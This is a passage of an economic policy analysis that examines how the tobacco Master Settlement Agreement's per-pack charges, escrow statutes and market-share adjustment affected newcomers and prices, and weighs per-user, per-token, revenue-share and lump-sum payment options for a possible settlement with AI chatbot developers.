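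The example is worse for newcomers than Bulow's description suggests, because a company that opened after the base year would have no exemption. It would owe $1 on every ton, while established companies paid less than 20 cents on average. Any exemption based on past sales is a warning sign in a draft settlement. However, Bulow and Klemperer recommended small exemptions of this kind for cigarettes, because companies would then accept a higher charge. They estimated that with a charge of $1.10 a pack and an exemption for 10 percent of earlier sales, the government would collect $17 billion a year and the companies would earn $1 billion more than with no charge.

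Defenders of the tobacco deals reasonably reply that higher cigarette prices were a health goal. Viscusi and Hersch, who criticize the MSA on many other grounds, accept that the form of the payment discourages smoking. A lump sum would have punished the companies without raising cigarette prices. In *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues apply a theory of regulation that explains why health campaigners and cigarette companies might support the same bargain. The theory's name, "bootleggers and Baptists," refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which suited both illegal sellers and preachers.

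Bulow answered that people worried about global warming still don't want oil companies to collude to raise prices. He would have had the tobacco companies pay the same damages and promise not to oppose an increase of about 35 cents in each state's cigarette tax. Legislators would then have voted openly on the price rise. He conceded that the negotiators may have feared that some states would refuse to raise the tax, which would have encouraged smuggling from those states and reduced revenue in the others. That was a real obstacle to the health goal, but it didn't justify letting defendants negotiate a nationwide price rise.

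Poorer smokers also bore more of the burden. Bulow and Klemperer reported that the 1998 Senate bill would have raised federal taxes by 9 percent for the average household with an income below $30,000, and by less than 1 percent for households with higher incomes. The companies also lost sales, so the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, exaggerated when it described smokers as paying the "entire cost" of the MSA, but its description is much closer to the truth than the states' description of the payments as damages.

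Under the MSA, as under the 1997 deal, signatories needed protection from newcomers. Bulow and Klemperer put the cost of manufacturing a pack at 20 cents, so a company that avoided a 40-cent charge would have had an enormous advantage. Signatories that accept a per-unit charge therefore have a strong reason to ask for something like the escrow statutes, which make outside firms set money aside for each cigarette they sell.

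### Charging newcomers for other companies' conduct

In an ordinary lawsuit, a defendant pays for harm that its wrongful conduct caused. Under the MSA, a company's charge depends on how many cigarettes it sells now, and would apply even if those cigarettes were completely safe. Viscusi and Hersch observe that past sales have no effect on the charge, although they are closely related to the medical costs the states were suing over. As a result, newcomers with no past conduct came to face the same rate as the original defendants.

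This weakens deterrence, because a company that stops deceiving its customers pays no less per unit. The charge can still be justified as a tax on the harm that cigarettes do now, but then it should be higher for more dangerous products. Bulow and Klemperer suggested a basic charge plus further charges for tar and nicotine, which would have given companies a reason to develop safer cigarettes.

Lump-sum payments are not necessarily tied to harm either. Under the 1998 Senate bill, Philip Morris would have paid 68 percent of the lump-sum damages, although it had sold only 23 percent of the tobacco since 1950. RJR had sold 31 percent and would have paid 7 percent. The negotiators had divided the damages according to the companies' market values, and RJR had taken on heavy debts in a 1989 buyout. But even a badly divided lump sum does not charge companies founded after the settlement.

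### The same forms applied to AI

An AI settlement could charge developers for each user, for each token (a small piece of text, often part of a word, that language models read and write), a share of revenue, or a lump sum. The table uses invented figures to compare these options. The established developer has 100 million users and annual revenue of $4 billion. The newcomer has 5 million users, who chat more but pay little, and revenue of $20 million. The continuing charges apply to both companies, and each form of payment costs the established developer $200 million, or 5 percent of its revenue.

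| Form of payment | Rate | Newcomer pays | Share of newcomer's revenue (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per user | $2 a year | $10 million | 50 |
| Per token | $1 per million tokens | $15 million | 75 |
| Share of revenue | 5 percent | $1 million | 5 |
| Lump sum for past conduct | None | Nothing | 0 |

Both companies face the same charges per user and per token, as cigarette companies did with the tobacco charge, but these charges take ten or fifteen times as large a share of the newcomer's revenue. Even the cheapest cigarettes brought in some money on every sale, whereas many chatbot users pay nothing.

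The tobacco reasoning about prices fails for those users, because a free product has no price to which the developer can add a per-user charge. The developer could instead show more advertisements, limit how much people can use the chatbot, switch them to a cheaper model or stop offering free access. Light users would lose access first, because the developer would pay the full charge for each of them and earn almost nothing in return. A company with subscribers or another profitable business could keep paying for its free users for longer than a start-up could.

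A charge per token would come closest to the tobacco case when businesses pay for a model by the token. Every seller's marginal cost would rise by the same amount, and prices would probably rise too. But a flat charge falls most heavily on cheap products. Using invented prices again, a charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of a model that sells for $10 per million tokens and triple the price of one that sells for 50 cents. Bulow and Klemperer found that flat cigarette taxes likewise favor expensive brands, while percentage taxes favor cheap ones. Since new companies often compete on price, a flat charge would tend to protect the established developers.

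A fixed charge also takes up a growing share of the price when prices fall quickly. Suppose the $10 price halves every year while the charge rises by 3 percent a year, the minimum annual increase in the MSA's payments. After three years the model sells for $1.25 and the charge is $1.09. Customers who can run an open-weight model on their own computers would then have good reason to do so, since nobody would be counting their tokens to apply the charge.

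A share of revenue avoids these problems and is the continuing charge that burdens a small company with cheap products the least, but it discourages spending on those products. Bulow and Klemperer show that a percentage tax works like a tax on profits combined with a tax on all costs, because a company has to earn back more than it spends. At a rate of 10 percent on top of the pretax price, spending another $1 million to improve a product pays off only if customers then spend more than $1.1 million extra, tax included. This was an attraction for cigarettes, where much of the spending went on advertising, but in AI it would also discourage spending on training and safety testing. A drafter would also have to decide, for example, how much of Google's revenue comes from a chatbot that it offers alongside its search engine.

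How well a per-unit charge works for the companies also depends on whether buyers accept higher prices. The ratio of 13 to 1 in the 1997 estimate depended on smokers continuing to buy. Suppose a subscription service has 10 million subscribers, who each pay $20 a month and bring in $5 of profit, and the company passes on a $2 charge in full. If subscribers respond as smokers did, 4 percent leave, and the charge raises almost $10 for each dollar of lost profit. If they are five times as responsive, 20 percent leave, and the charge raises only $1.60 for each dollar lost. A per-unit charge would then be much less useful to the companies for making customers pay for the settlement.

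The argument that higher prices protect health is also weaker for AI. The states' main allegation against OpenAI is that it misled people about safety, and charging more for a chatbot would not make claims about its safety more honest. A fee tied to a particular danger would be easier to defend, such as a fee for each account that an auditor finds a company wrongly opened for a child. This would follow the tar-and-nicotine principle, and a newcomer with good safeguards would owe little.

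In AI, as in tobacco, the main advantage of a lump sum is that it gives a company no reason to raise its prices and costs newcomers nothing. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment over pirated books took roughly this form. But the cigarette companies paid from large and steady profits, while many AI developers depend on investors. A large lump sum could leave such a developer with less money to train its next model. That would weaken the signatory against its rivals rather than entrench it, unless the rivals were smaller defendants that the same settlement had bankrupted.

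A fixed total split by market share may be the worst form of payment for newcomers in a growing AI market. Cigarette sales were shrinking, and a company often gained a customer only by taking one from a competitor. But many new chatbot users come from outside the market, so δ would be closer to 1, and a leader with half the market would pay only about half the average charge for each one it added. Growth would gradually reduce the average charge, which would help every company that survived the early years, but a newcomer would face the highest charge when it had the least revenue.

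## Deciding what firms that do not sign must do

A cigarette company that agrees to pay about 40 cents on every pack will want to know what its competitors must pay. R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement*, the full text of the MSA, has different terms for the four original signatories, the firms that joined them and outside firms.

### The original and later signatories

The original signatories are Philip Morris, RJR, Brown and Williamson, and Lorillard. Each year they split a base payment by market share. This payment rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2008 onward, before adjustments for inflation, sales volume and other factors. None of the four can leave the agreement. They also can't sell a brand for the US market to a company that won't take on the same obligations for it, so Philip Morris could not escape the payments by selling Marlboro.

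Any other manufacturer may also sign. The MSA calls such a firm a "subsequent" manufacturer no matter when it joined, and its payments depend on its history. A firm that already sold cigarettes and signed within 60 days, by January 22, 1999, got an exempted market share equal to its 1998 share or 125 percent of its 1997 share, whichever was greater. The firm pays nothing until its share exceeds that amount, and then pays only on the excess.

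Suppose a small firm had 0.4 percent of the market in 1997 and 0.45 percent in 1998 (invented figures). Its exempted share is 0.5 percent. If it grows to 0.8 percent, it pays the full rate on the 0.3 percent above its exempted share and nothing on the rest. At a full rate of 40 cents a pack, it pays an average of 15 cents a pack. A firm of the same size that started in 1999 has no exempted share and pays 40 cents on every pack.

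This exemption is the clearest barrier to entry in the MSA, since two firms of equal size pay different amounts only because one is older. It protects small established firms more than the four large ones, which have no exempted share. The exemption presumably helped persuade small firms to sign quickly. It also gives them a reason to stop growing once they reach their exempted share, because they pay nothing on an extra pack below it and 40 cents on an extra pack above it.

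Liggett, the smallest of the five main companies, did especially well. It had settled with some states in 1997, before its larger rivals, and joined the MSA the next year, according to Hering. It had 1.3 percent of the market in 1997, so the formula gave it an exempted share of at least 1.6 percent, or about 390 million packs a year at 1997 sales. Liggett had been earning 6 cents a pack. Viscusi and Hersch put the MSA charge at 33 cents a pack. If Liggett's prices rose by that much and it paid no charge, it would have earned 39 cents a pack. Competition among cheap brands probably kept it from collecting the full increase, but even a third of it would have nearly tripled its profit per pack.

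The four original signatories protected themselves against a larger company using Liggett to get cheap terms. If a state applied Liggett's earlier settlement to a company that merged with Liggett, or to a brand that Liggett bought, the state would have to give the four equally good terms.

The same clause covers a state's settlement with any outside firm. If a state gave a new company a lighter deal because of its clean record, perhaps a lower cost per pack, it would have to improve its terms for Philip Morris and the other three as well, unless all four agreed to waive the clause. Leniency toward a newcomer therefore puts at risk the much larger payments the state receives from those four.

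A newcomer can still join the MSA at any time without triggering that clause. It must then pay, with interest, whatever it would have owed if it had been a signatory from the start, so a company that sold cigarettes for five years before signing owes five years of arrears. In return, the states release it from claims over its past conduct and from claims for money over the use of cigarettes it makes in the future. Because the release covers future cigarettes, it has some value even to a firm with no past conduct.

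### The escrow statute

The MSA includes a model escrow statute for states to enact. Under it, a manufacturer must either join the MSA or deposit money in escrow for each cigarette it sells in the state. The table shows the deposit rates before adjustment for inflation, with the payments the original signatories owed for the same year's sales.

| Year of sale | Deposit per cigarette | Deposit per pack of 20 (cents) | Original signatories' base payment the following year |
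|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $0.0094241 | 18.8 | $4.5 billion |
| 2000 | $0.0104712 | 20.9 | $5 billion |
| 2001 and 2002 | $0.0136125 | 27.2 | $6.5 billion |
| 2003 to 2006 | $0.0167539 | 33.5 | $8 billion |
| 2007 onward | $0.0188482 | 37.7 | $9 billion |

Dividing any of the base payments by the deposit per cigarette gives about 477.5 billion cigarettes, close to what the industry sold in 1997. The drafters evidently set the deposit by dividing what the signatories would pay by a year's sales. They did not need to estimate how much harm an outside firm's cigarettes would do, or how likely the firm was to lose a lawsuit.

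The outside firm owns the deposit and receives the interest, but it can't withdraw the principal. A bank holds the money for 25 years. During that time, the money can go toward a judgment or settlement with the state over the kinds of claims from which the MSA released signatories. The firm then gets back any unclaimed money. Deposits for 1999 sales were due in April 2000, so the oldest unclaimed ones could go back to manufacturers in April 2025.

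A deposit costs a firm less than a payment of the same size, but the cost can still be substantial. If the account earns 4 percent a year and the firm's investors expect 12 percent, a dollar locked up for 25 years is worth about 37 cents to the firm, counting both the interest and the eventual refund. The deposit of 37.7 cents a pack therefore costs it about 24 cents. If its investors expect 20 percent, as those who back a risky new company might, the cost rises to about 30 cents. These rates are invented, but a deposit is costly for any firm whose capital costs more than the account earns. The firm also gets no release, so it can still be sued.

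If a firm does not deposit the required money, a court can fine it up to the amount it withheld, or up to three times that amount if it acted knowingly. After a second knowing violation, the court can ban the firm from selling cigarettes in the state for up to two years.

### The loophole and the lists of approved brands

The first escrow statutes also let a firm reclaim any money it had deposited in a state beyond what that state would have received if the firm had joined the MSA. This rule had a large unintended effect, because the MSA divides each signatory's payments among the states by fixed percentages, regardless of where the signatory sells its cigarettes.

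Suppose an outside firm sells 100 million packs, all in a state that gets 2 percent of MSA payments. At 37.7 cents a pack, it deposits $37.7 million in escrow. As a signatory it would have owed about the same amount in total, but only 2 percent, or about $750,000, would have gone to that state. The firm can therefore reclaim almost $37 million, leaving less than 1 cent a pack in escrow. Hering gives the real example of Missouri, whose share was slightly over 2 percent, so a firm that sold nearly all its cigarettes there could reclaim just under 98 percent of its deposit.

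A firm that sold evenly across the country got almost nothing back, because about 2 percent of its deposits would be in such a state, the same share the state would have received under the MSA. The loophole therefore rewarded firms for concentrating their sales in one or a few states. Many small companies start that way because they need fewer distributors, so the loophole made entry cheaper. It also reduced the money available for future claims.

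By 2018, all but one state had closed the loophole. Under the amended statutes, a firm compares its deposit with the full amount it would have paid under the MSA for the same sales, rather than with one state's share of that amount. In the example above, the deposit and the full amount are about equal, so the whole $37.7 million stays in escrow.

States also had trouble collecting the deposits. A firm could start selling in January and owe nothing until April of the following year, so up to 16 months could pass before a state could sue. By then a foreign manufacturer might be hard to find or hard to force to pay. States responded with laws creating lists of approved manufacturers and brands. Nobody may put a tax stamp on an unlisted brand, and officials can seize unlisted cigarettes as contraband.

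To get its brands listed, an outside firm must have an agent in the state who can accept legal papers, an escrow agreement that the state has approved, and no unpaid deposits or judgments. Some states also require quarterly deposits. These are reasonable ways to stop firms from leaving without paying. However, the original statute let a newcomer sell first and pay later, while the lists require it to get approval from each state before selling there.

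### The market-share adjustment

The MSA gives states a financial reason to pass an escrow statute. If the signatories lose enough of the market to outside firms, they can pay the states less.

The calculation starts with the combined 1997 market share of all the firms that have signed, and subtracts two percentage points. If the signatories' combined share in the latest year is lower than the result, the difference is called the market share loss. Payments fall by 3 percent for each percentage point of this loss. In symbols, with S₁₉₉₇ and S for the signatories' shares in 1997 and the latest year:

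Loss = S₁₉₉₇ − 2 − S

Reduction in payments (percent) = 3 × Loss

Suppose the signatories had 99 percent of the market in 1997 and have 92 percent now. Subtracting 2 from 99 gives 97, which is 5 points above 92, so the loss is 5 points and the reduction is 15 percent. If the states were due $8 billion, the base payment for 2004 to 2007, they could lose $1.2 billion.

The reduction is three times the loss until the loss reaches 16⅔ percentage points, which gives a reduction of 50 percent. After that the reduction grows more slowly, and would reach 100 percent only if the signatories had no sales left.

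Two other conditions must hold for a reduction. A firm of economic consultants must find that the disadvantages caused by the MSA were a significant factor in the loss, and the companies that signed at the start must not have shipped more cigarettes that year than in 1997. Shipments were unlikely to exceed the 1997 level in a shrinking market, but a similar condition in an AI settlement might prevent any reduction for years, because the signatories' sales could grow even as they lost market share.

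A state avoids the reduction entirely if it had an escrow statute in force throughout the year and "diligently enforced" it. The other states then absorb its share. The table continues the example for a state that gets 2 percent of the payments, or $160 million.

| States that failed to enforce diligently | Reduction in each one's payments (percent) | Loss for a state due $160 million, if it is one of them |
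|---|---|---|
| All of them | 15 | $24 million |
| States due 20 percent of payments in total | 75 | $120 million |
| Only this state | 100 | $160 million |

The penalty for failing to enforce is much larger when other states do enforce. A single state that decided to leave small manufacturers alone could lose its entire payment for the year. The signatories would not recover the remaining $1.04 billion, since no state loses more than it was due, and the signatories would recover nothing if every state enforced its statute.

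The multiplier also makes the reduction much larger than the profit on the lost sales. One percent of the 1997 market was about 240 million packs, on which the companies earned about $79 million at Bulow and Klemperer's average of 33 cents a pack. The reduction, at 3 percent of $8 billion, is $240 million. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies might also have lost money by cutting prices to keep their other customers. Still, the reduction is reasonably described as "punitive" in slides on the Kentucky Legislature's website.

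The states can reduce the danger by persuading outside firms to sign. A company founded after 1997 that signs adds nothing to the signatories' 1997 market share, but its current sales count toward their current share. If a newcomer with 2 percent of the market signed in the example above, the signatories' loss of market share would fall from 5 points to 3, and the possible reduction from $1.2 billion to $720 million. State officials therefore have a financial reason to encourage newcomers to join, apart from any concern about health.

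The adjustment may also weaken competition among the original signatories. They divide the savings by a formula that first favors companies whose share among the four has fallen since 1997, at a starting rate of $20 per thousand cigarettes, or 40 cents a pack. A company that lost customers to Philip Morris could get some compensation from the states whenever an adjustment was available, so it has slightly less reason to compete for those customers.

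### How much choice legislatures had

In theory, a state could write its own statute under the MSA, as long as it "effectively and fully neutralizes the cost disadvantages" that signatories face against outside firms. But only the model statute qualifies automatically. The consultants decide whether any other version meets the standard, and their decision is final unless later events justify reconsidering it. The signatories and the states may communicate with the consultants about this decision, but outside firms may not.

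If a state enacted the model statute without changes and a court struck it down despite the state's best efforts to defend it, the state could lose at most 65 percent of its payment in a year. A state that enacted its own version had no such limit on its losses. The signatories also promised to support the model statute, but only if legislators introduced it unchanged and apart from any other proposal.

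Exempting very small manufacturers would have left some of the signatories' cost disadvantage in place, so the consultants would probably have had to reject the exemption. The terms therefore strongly discouraged legislatures from amending the text to favor newcomers.

### More than twenty years of disputes

Under the MSA, a panel of three former federal judges arbitrates disputes over these calculations. The hardest question has been whether a state diligently enforced its statute. The MSA does not define diligent enforcement, according to the Kentucky slides.

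Iowa's case gives some idea of what arbitrators look for. In 2021 a panel unanimously found that the state had been diligent. The panel praised Iowa for refining its efforts and adopting stronger enforcement tools as it gained experience, according to River Cities' Reader's *National Arbitration Panel Once Again Backs Iowa Tobacco Payment Dispute* (2021). This is a sensible way to judge a tax collector, but a state that wants to be safe will keep tightening its treatment of outside firms because it can't know how much enforcement a future panel will consider enough.

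Even after winning, Iowa remained in what the state called "slow-moving and massive arbitration proceedings" covering later years until it settled in 2023, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Iowa Reaches MSA Settlement with Tobacco Manufacturers Ending 18 Year Legal Dispute* (2023).

Most states have settled. Altria's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report from the parent company of Philip Morris, reports that 39 states and territories had joined a single settlement by December 2025. Philip Morris has received $1.47 billion from it since 2014 and expects further credits through 2041. It has received another $646 million from a separate, open-ended settlement with New York. The adjustment has been worth more than $2.1 billion to Philip Morris, the market leader, in those two settlements alone.

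The remaining disputes are old. Arbitrators found that Washington, Missouri and New Mexico did not enforce their statutes diligently in 2004. By late April 2026, they had also ruled that Maryland, Ohio and Wisconsin were diligent from 2005 to 2007, that Washington was not, and that Missouri was not in 2005, the only one of those years they had decided for Missouri. Nobody had scheduled proceedings for 2008 or later years, so states that have not settled may have to defend enforcement decisions that officials made nearly two decades ago.

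They keep fighting because the sums are large. Massachusetts settled seven years of disputes in 2024 for $600 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). Washington agreed to take $277 million from RJR and other companies in April 2025, and later about $66 million from Philip Morris, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal*. The Philip Morris deal covers disputes only through 2015. The settlements released payments that the companies had disputed or withheld and did not impose new penalties. Altria's accounts record the same settlements as gains, with credits to Philip Morris of $28 million from Massachusetts and $53 million from Washington.

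The signatories have also had disputes with each other. RJR and other companies accused Philip Morris of underpaying in connection with their Washington settlement, which Philip Morris had not joined. *Court Compels Tobacco Company Arbitration Of $277M State Settlement* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a judge sent this dispute to arbitration too. These disputes give anyone drafting an AI settlement a practical reason not to tie payments to market share, which is even harder to measure for chatbots than for cigarettes.

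### Fair security or a charge for other companies' wrongs

Viscusi and Hersch's complaint that newcomers pay for other companies' deception is only partly right. A firm's deposits can cover only claims against that firm, and it gets back any unused money after 25 years. But even a firm that never deceives anyone loses the use of its deposits for those 25 years, and the deposit rate is based on what the original defendants agreed to pay.

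Defenders answer that an outside firm could otherwise undercut the signatories, sell large numbers of cheap cigarettes and close before its customers fell ill. Preventing this is the model statute's stated purpose. Smoking-related diseases often take decades to appear, so a state might win a lawsuit and have nothing to collect. Hering adds that outside firms are exempt from the MSA's advertising restrictions as well as its payments. If they had taken over the market, the settlement would have lost much of its value for public health.

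The risk that firms will have no money left to pay claims justifies some kind of deposit. It does not explain why the deposit should match the signatories' payments so exactly, or why the MSA's test for a state's law is whether it removes the signatories' cost disadvantage. A fund designed only to pay future claims would require more from a firm with dangerous products or a bad record and less from one with good insurance, but the escrow statute treats them alike. The statute's main effect on prices is to stop outside firms from passing on what they save by not joining the settlement.

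The defenders' strongest argument is therefore that exempting new brands would defeat the health goal of higher cigarette prices. This justifies treating old and new firms equally, but not giving older small firms an exempted share or threatening states with the loss of their payments.

### Options for an AI settlement

The simplest option is to place no duty on outside firms. This works well if signatories pay a lump sum for past conduct, because that gives newcomers no cost advantage to offset. States could still sue an outside firm under their existing consumer protection laws if it misled people. The option is less stable if the signatories' costs rise with use, because they would then have the same reason the cigarette companies had to want a law that covers their competitors.

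A settlement can also let any developer join on equal terms. The MSA was open to newcomers but treated them unequally, since only firms that existed in 1997 or 1998 and signed quickly could get an exempted share. An AI settlement should not give discounts based on past market share or charge new signatories back payments for years when they had done nothing wrong. It also needs to specify what newcomers get for joining. A release of claims over future conduct would make joining attractive, as it did for cigarette makers, but it would be dangerous for products that change as fast as chatbots, because the states would give up claims over systems that had not yet been built. Certainty about which safety measures the states will accept may be a better incentive.

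Joining should remain a real choice. A state should be able to give a small developer a lighter settlement without also lowering what OpenAI owes. A drafter should therefore refuse any clause like the one that guarantees the original cigarette companies the best terms.

If outside firms do have to pay, a size threshold can protect the smallest. Under the invented charge of $2 per user from the earlier comparison, an established developer with 100 million users pays $200 million and a newcomer with 5 million pays $10 million. If every company's first 10 million users are free, the established developer pays $180 million and the newcomer pays nothing. This threshold resembles the exempted shares in the MSA, but it gives every firm the same allowance, including firms that do not yet exist.

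The charge should apply only to users above the threshold. If a company that reached 10 million users owed $2 for each of them, one more user would cost it $20 million, and it would have a strong reason to stop growing or split in two. To prevent splitting, the threshold also needs a rule that counts companies under common ownership together.

Size thresholds work better for payments than for safety duties. A revenue threshold might have exempted Character.AI despite its many users. A user threshold would have covered it, but the company might not have been able to afford the duties. A drafter may need to apply the most important protections for children to firms of every size and make them cheaper for small firms to provide.

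The last option is for a legislature to pass a separate statute covering the whole market. The statute must be separate in substance, which can be tested by asking whether the state would receive the same settlement payment if its legislature voted no. The escrow statutes fail this test because states had to enact them or risk losing settlement money.

Such a statute could deal with firms that can't pay claims, and it wouldn't have to copy the tobacco escrow. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that AI firms can have this problem. But the harms in the current chatbot lawsuits came to light within a few years, so there is little reason to hold a developer's money for 25 years. A state could instead require companion-chatbot companies to carry insurance or post a bond, with the amount based on the risks of their own products. Before making coverage compulsory, the legislature should confirm that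 insurers would sell it to new firms at a price they can afford.

The statute would also have to specify who owes the duty when one company publishes an open-weight model and another builds a chatbot with it. The MSA generally places the duty on whoever makes cigarettes for the US market, but if a foreign maker did not intend its cigarettes for that market, the duty falls on the first buyer who resells them there. For claims about how a chatbot treats its users, the closest equivalent is the company that offers it to the public. Placing the duty on that company would let developers keep publishing models that newcomers can use, while holding the newcomers responsible for what they sell.

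## What happened to the cigarette market after 1998

The escrow statutes and the market-share adjustment were meant to stop outside firms from taking customers from the companies that signed the MSA. For the first five years, these measures mostly failed. The four original signatories sold about 97.5 percent of American cigarettes in 1998 and about 84 percent in 2003. By then, however, they were charging far more per pack, and their profits had recovered. There is therefore evidence both that the settlement protected the big companies and that it hurt them.

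### Who sold the cigarettes

The shares from 1999 onward come from the official series of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023). The original signatories' shares for 1997 and 1998 are trade estimates that Viscusi and Hersch collected. The outside firms' share for 1997 is derived from NAAG's calculations of how much share the signatories later lost. *The Role of Retail Prices and Promotions in Determining Cigarette Brand Market* (Tauras, Peck and Chaloupka, 2006) reports the prices, which are averages from store checkout records in 50 local markets. They are for the last quarter of each year, except 2002, when they are for the second quarter. They include excise taxes and are not adjusted for inflation.

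| Year | Original signatories (percent) | Later signatories (percent) | Outside firms (percent) | Premium pack | Deep-discount pack | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 97.6 | about 2 | 0.4 | $1.92 | $1.22 | |
| 1998 | 97.5 | – | – | $2.22 | $1.39 | States and companies sign the MSA |
| 1999 | 93.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | $2.81 | $1.82 | Philip Morris buys three Liggett brands |
| 2000 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 3.4 | $3.01 | $1.65 | |
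| 2001 | 89.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | $3.23 | $1.60 | |
| 2002 | 85.4 | 7.7 | 6.9 | $3.31 | $1.65 | |
| 2003 | 83.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 | – | – | Most states now have lists of approved brands |
| 2004 | 84.2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | – | – | RJR and Brown and Williamson merge; most states have closed the escrow loophole |
| 2005 | 84.2 | 9.7 | 6.1 | – | – | |
| 2007 | 84.8 | 9.6 | 5.7 | – | – | |
| 2009 | 82.8 | 10.8 | 6.5 | – | – | New federal tobacco law and tax increase |
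| 2015 | 84.3 | 8.8 | 6.9 | – | – | RJR's parent company buys Lorillard |
| 2017 | 84.0 | 9.3 | 6.7 | – | – | |
| 2019 | 81.3 | 10.4 | 8.2 | – | – | |
| 2021 | 78.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 | – | – | |
| 2022 | 76.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 | – | – | |

Some of the drop between 1998 and 1999 comes from the change of source. But in NAAG's figures alone, the original signatories lost almost 10 percentage points of market share between 1999 and 2003. This loss is the best-supported fact about the market after the MSA, and it rules out the simplest version of the critics' case, that the settlement froze the big companies' share.

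Roughly half of the lost share went to other companies that had signed the settlement. Some of that share was sold rather than being lost to competition. Brown and Williamson sold six discount brands to a smaller company, Commonwealth Brands, whose market share rose from 1.1 percent in 1999 to 3.5 percent in 2005. Liggett, which paid nothing on its exempted share, grew from 1.3 percent of the market in 1997 to 2.2 percent in 2003.

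Among the big companies, RJR and Brown and Williamson lost the most market share. Tauras and colleagues report that RJR fell from 24.2 percent in 1997 to 19.8 percent in 2003, and Brown and Williamson from 15.9 to 9.8 percent. Over the same period, Philip Morris slipped from 48.1 to 45.8 percent, and Lorillard's share barely changed. RJR and Brown and Williamson had sold the most discount cigarettes, so they had the most customers who already shopped on price.

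### Prices rose by more than the charge

The settlement charge of about 40 cents a pack explains only part of the increase in what smokers paid. The average price of a pack rose by 73 cents, or about 30 percent, between 1998 and 1999, according to *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004). Bigger coupons and promotions offset 9 cents of that, so smokers paid 64 cents more.

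The gap between the price increase and the charge kept growing. Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, calculate that the national average price, excluding increases in state and federal taxes, rose by more than a dollar between 1997 and the end of 2002, when the charge was 44 cents. They find that smokers moving to better brands, which a flat charge encourages, could explain about 7 cents of the increase.

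The evidence is strong that the large companies raised prices by more than the settlement cost them per pack. It is harder to establish why they could do so. One possible reason is the effect of a per-unit charge in a market with few firms. Sloan and colleagues also point to addiction, because the smokers who stay after a price rise are the most addicted and so the least likely to quit over the next one. The companies may also have stopped undercutting each other, which of the three explanations would reflect worst on the settlement.

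### Profits and share prices

Sloan and colleagues used the companies' annual reports to compare revenue and profit in 1990 to 1998 with those in 1999 to 2002. They extended the trend from the earlier years to 2002 and tested whether the later figures differed from it. They also compared the later figures with the earlier average.

Revenue from American cigarette sales after the MSA was higher than both the extended trend line and the 1990 to 1998 average, even though the number of cigarettes sold fell from 452 billion in 1998 to 408 billion in 1999 and 390 billion in 2002. Profit was clearly above the extended trend line but not distinguishable from the 1990 to 1998 average. It had dipped just before the MSA and then returned to about its pre-1997 level. This is good evidence that the MSA did the companies no great harm, but weak evidence that it made them more profitable than normal. The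 figures also leave out Brown and Williamson, the company losing customers fastest, because its British parent did not file the same reports.

Tobacco shareholders did better than investors in similar industries or in the stock market as a whole. With dividends included, $100 invested in tobacco companies at the start of 1999 was worth $162 at the end of 2002, compared with $112 in the other industries those companies belonged to, such as food, beer and hotels, and $73 in the S&P 500. The comparison with similar industries is fairer, because the stock market as a whole fell sharply in those years. Among the tobacco companies, RJR's shares did best. An investment of $100 in RJR grew to $277, while the same investment in Lorillard grew to only $123, even though RJR was losing market share and Lorillard was not. Market share is evidently a poor guide to how a company's shareholders fared.

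These returns are a poor measure of the MSA's effect. Investors had known about the negotiations for months, so share prices should already have reflected their expectations of the deal by the start of 1999. Tobacco shares jumped on the day the parties reached the deal, then fell the next day to below where they had started. The gains came later, when other news was also affecting share prices. Some of it was bad for the companies. After the MSA, juries began awarding smokers enormous sums, including $145 billion in punitive damages in a Florida class action, an award that a higher court overturned. Sloan and colleagues concede that the companies might have been worth even more if the states had never sued.

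### How the leaders could lose customers and still gain

A price rise can increase the leaders' profits even while it drives customers to small firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading companies sell 98 of every 100 packs and earn 33 cents on each, or about $32 in total. A settlement charges them 40 cents a pack, and they raise their prices by 60 cents, so they now earn 53 cents a pack. Smokers then buy only 88 packs, 75 from the leaders and 13 from small firms. The leaders' profit rises to about $40, although their market share falls from 98 to 85 percent.

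If the leaders cut their price by 20 cents to win those customers back and recovered 8 of the 13 packs, they would earn 33 cents on 83 packs, or about $27. Their profit would fall by $12 or $13 because their loyal customers would pay the lower price too. The leaders therefore make more money by keeping their price high. Economists call this high price a price umbrella, since small firms can shelter under it by charging somewhat less.

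Actual prices followed this pattern, with a delay. When the companies raised prices after signing, the increases were at first similar: between the last quarter of 1998 and the first quarter of 1999, premium packs rose by 37 cents and deep-discount packs by 33 cents. But from early 2000 to the middle of 2002, premium packs rose from $2.87 to $3.31 while deep-discount packs fell from $1.85 to $1.65. The difference between them was then $1.66, twice the 83 cents it had been when the states signed the MSA.

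New firms entered the market. Tauras and colleagues report that the number of companies making cigarettes in the United States rose from 9 in 1997 to 13 in 2002, and that imports rose from 3.2 billion cigarettes in 1995 to 22.7 billion in 2004. Specialist tobacco shops, which stocked many of the cheap brands, increased from about 3,900 to 6,200 between 1997 and 2002. The study's checkout records mostly missed those shops, so it probably understates how many smokers switched to cheap brands.

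Outside firms were probably also avoiding some of their escrow deposits. Between late 1998 and mid-2002, the federal cigarette tax rose by 15 cents a pack, and the deposit on a pack sold in 2002 was about 27 cents. A firm that paid both in full and passed them on would have raised its price by about 42 cents, but the average price of a deep-discount pack rose by only 26 cents. Cheaper manufacturing or thinner profits could explain some of the difference, as could the fact that a deposit costs a firm less than an outright payment, but the loophole and non-payment are obvious candidates.

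Loyal premium smokers made the strategy affordable. Tauras and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent rise in premium prices reduced the premium brands' share of the market by only 1.9 percent in the short run, while the same rise in deep-discount prices reduced that tier's share by 6.3 percent.

To judge whether an AI settlement had harmed competition, an evaluator would need to know what the leading companies charged and earned per customer. A growing number of small chatbot companies, or a shrinking market share for OpenAI, would not be enough to show that competition was unharmed.

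### After the states closed the loophole

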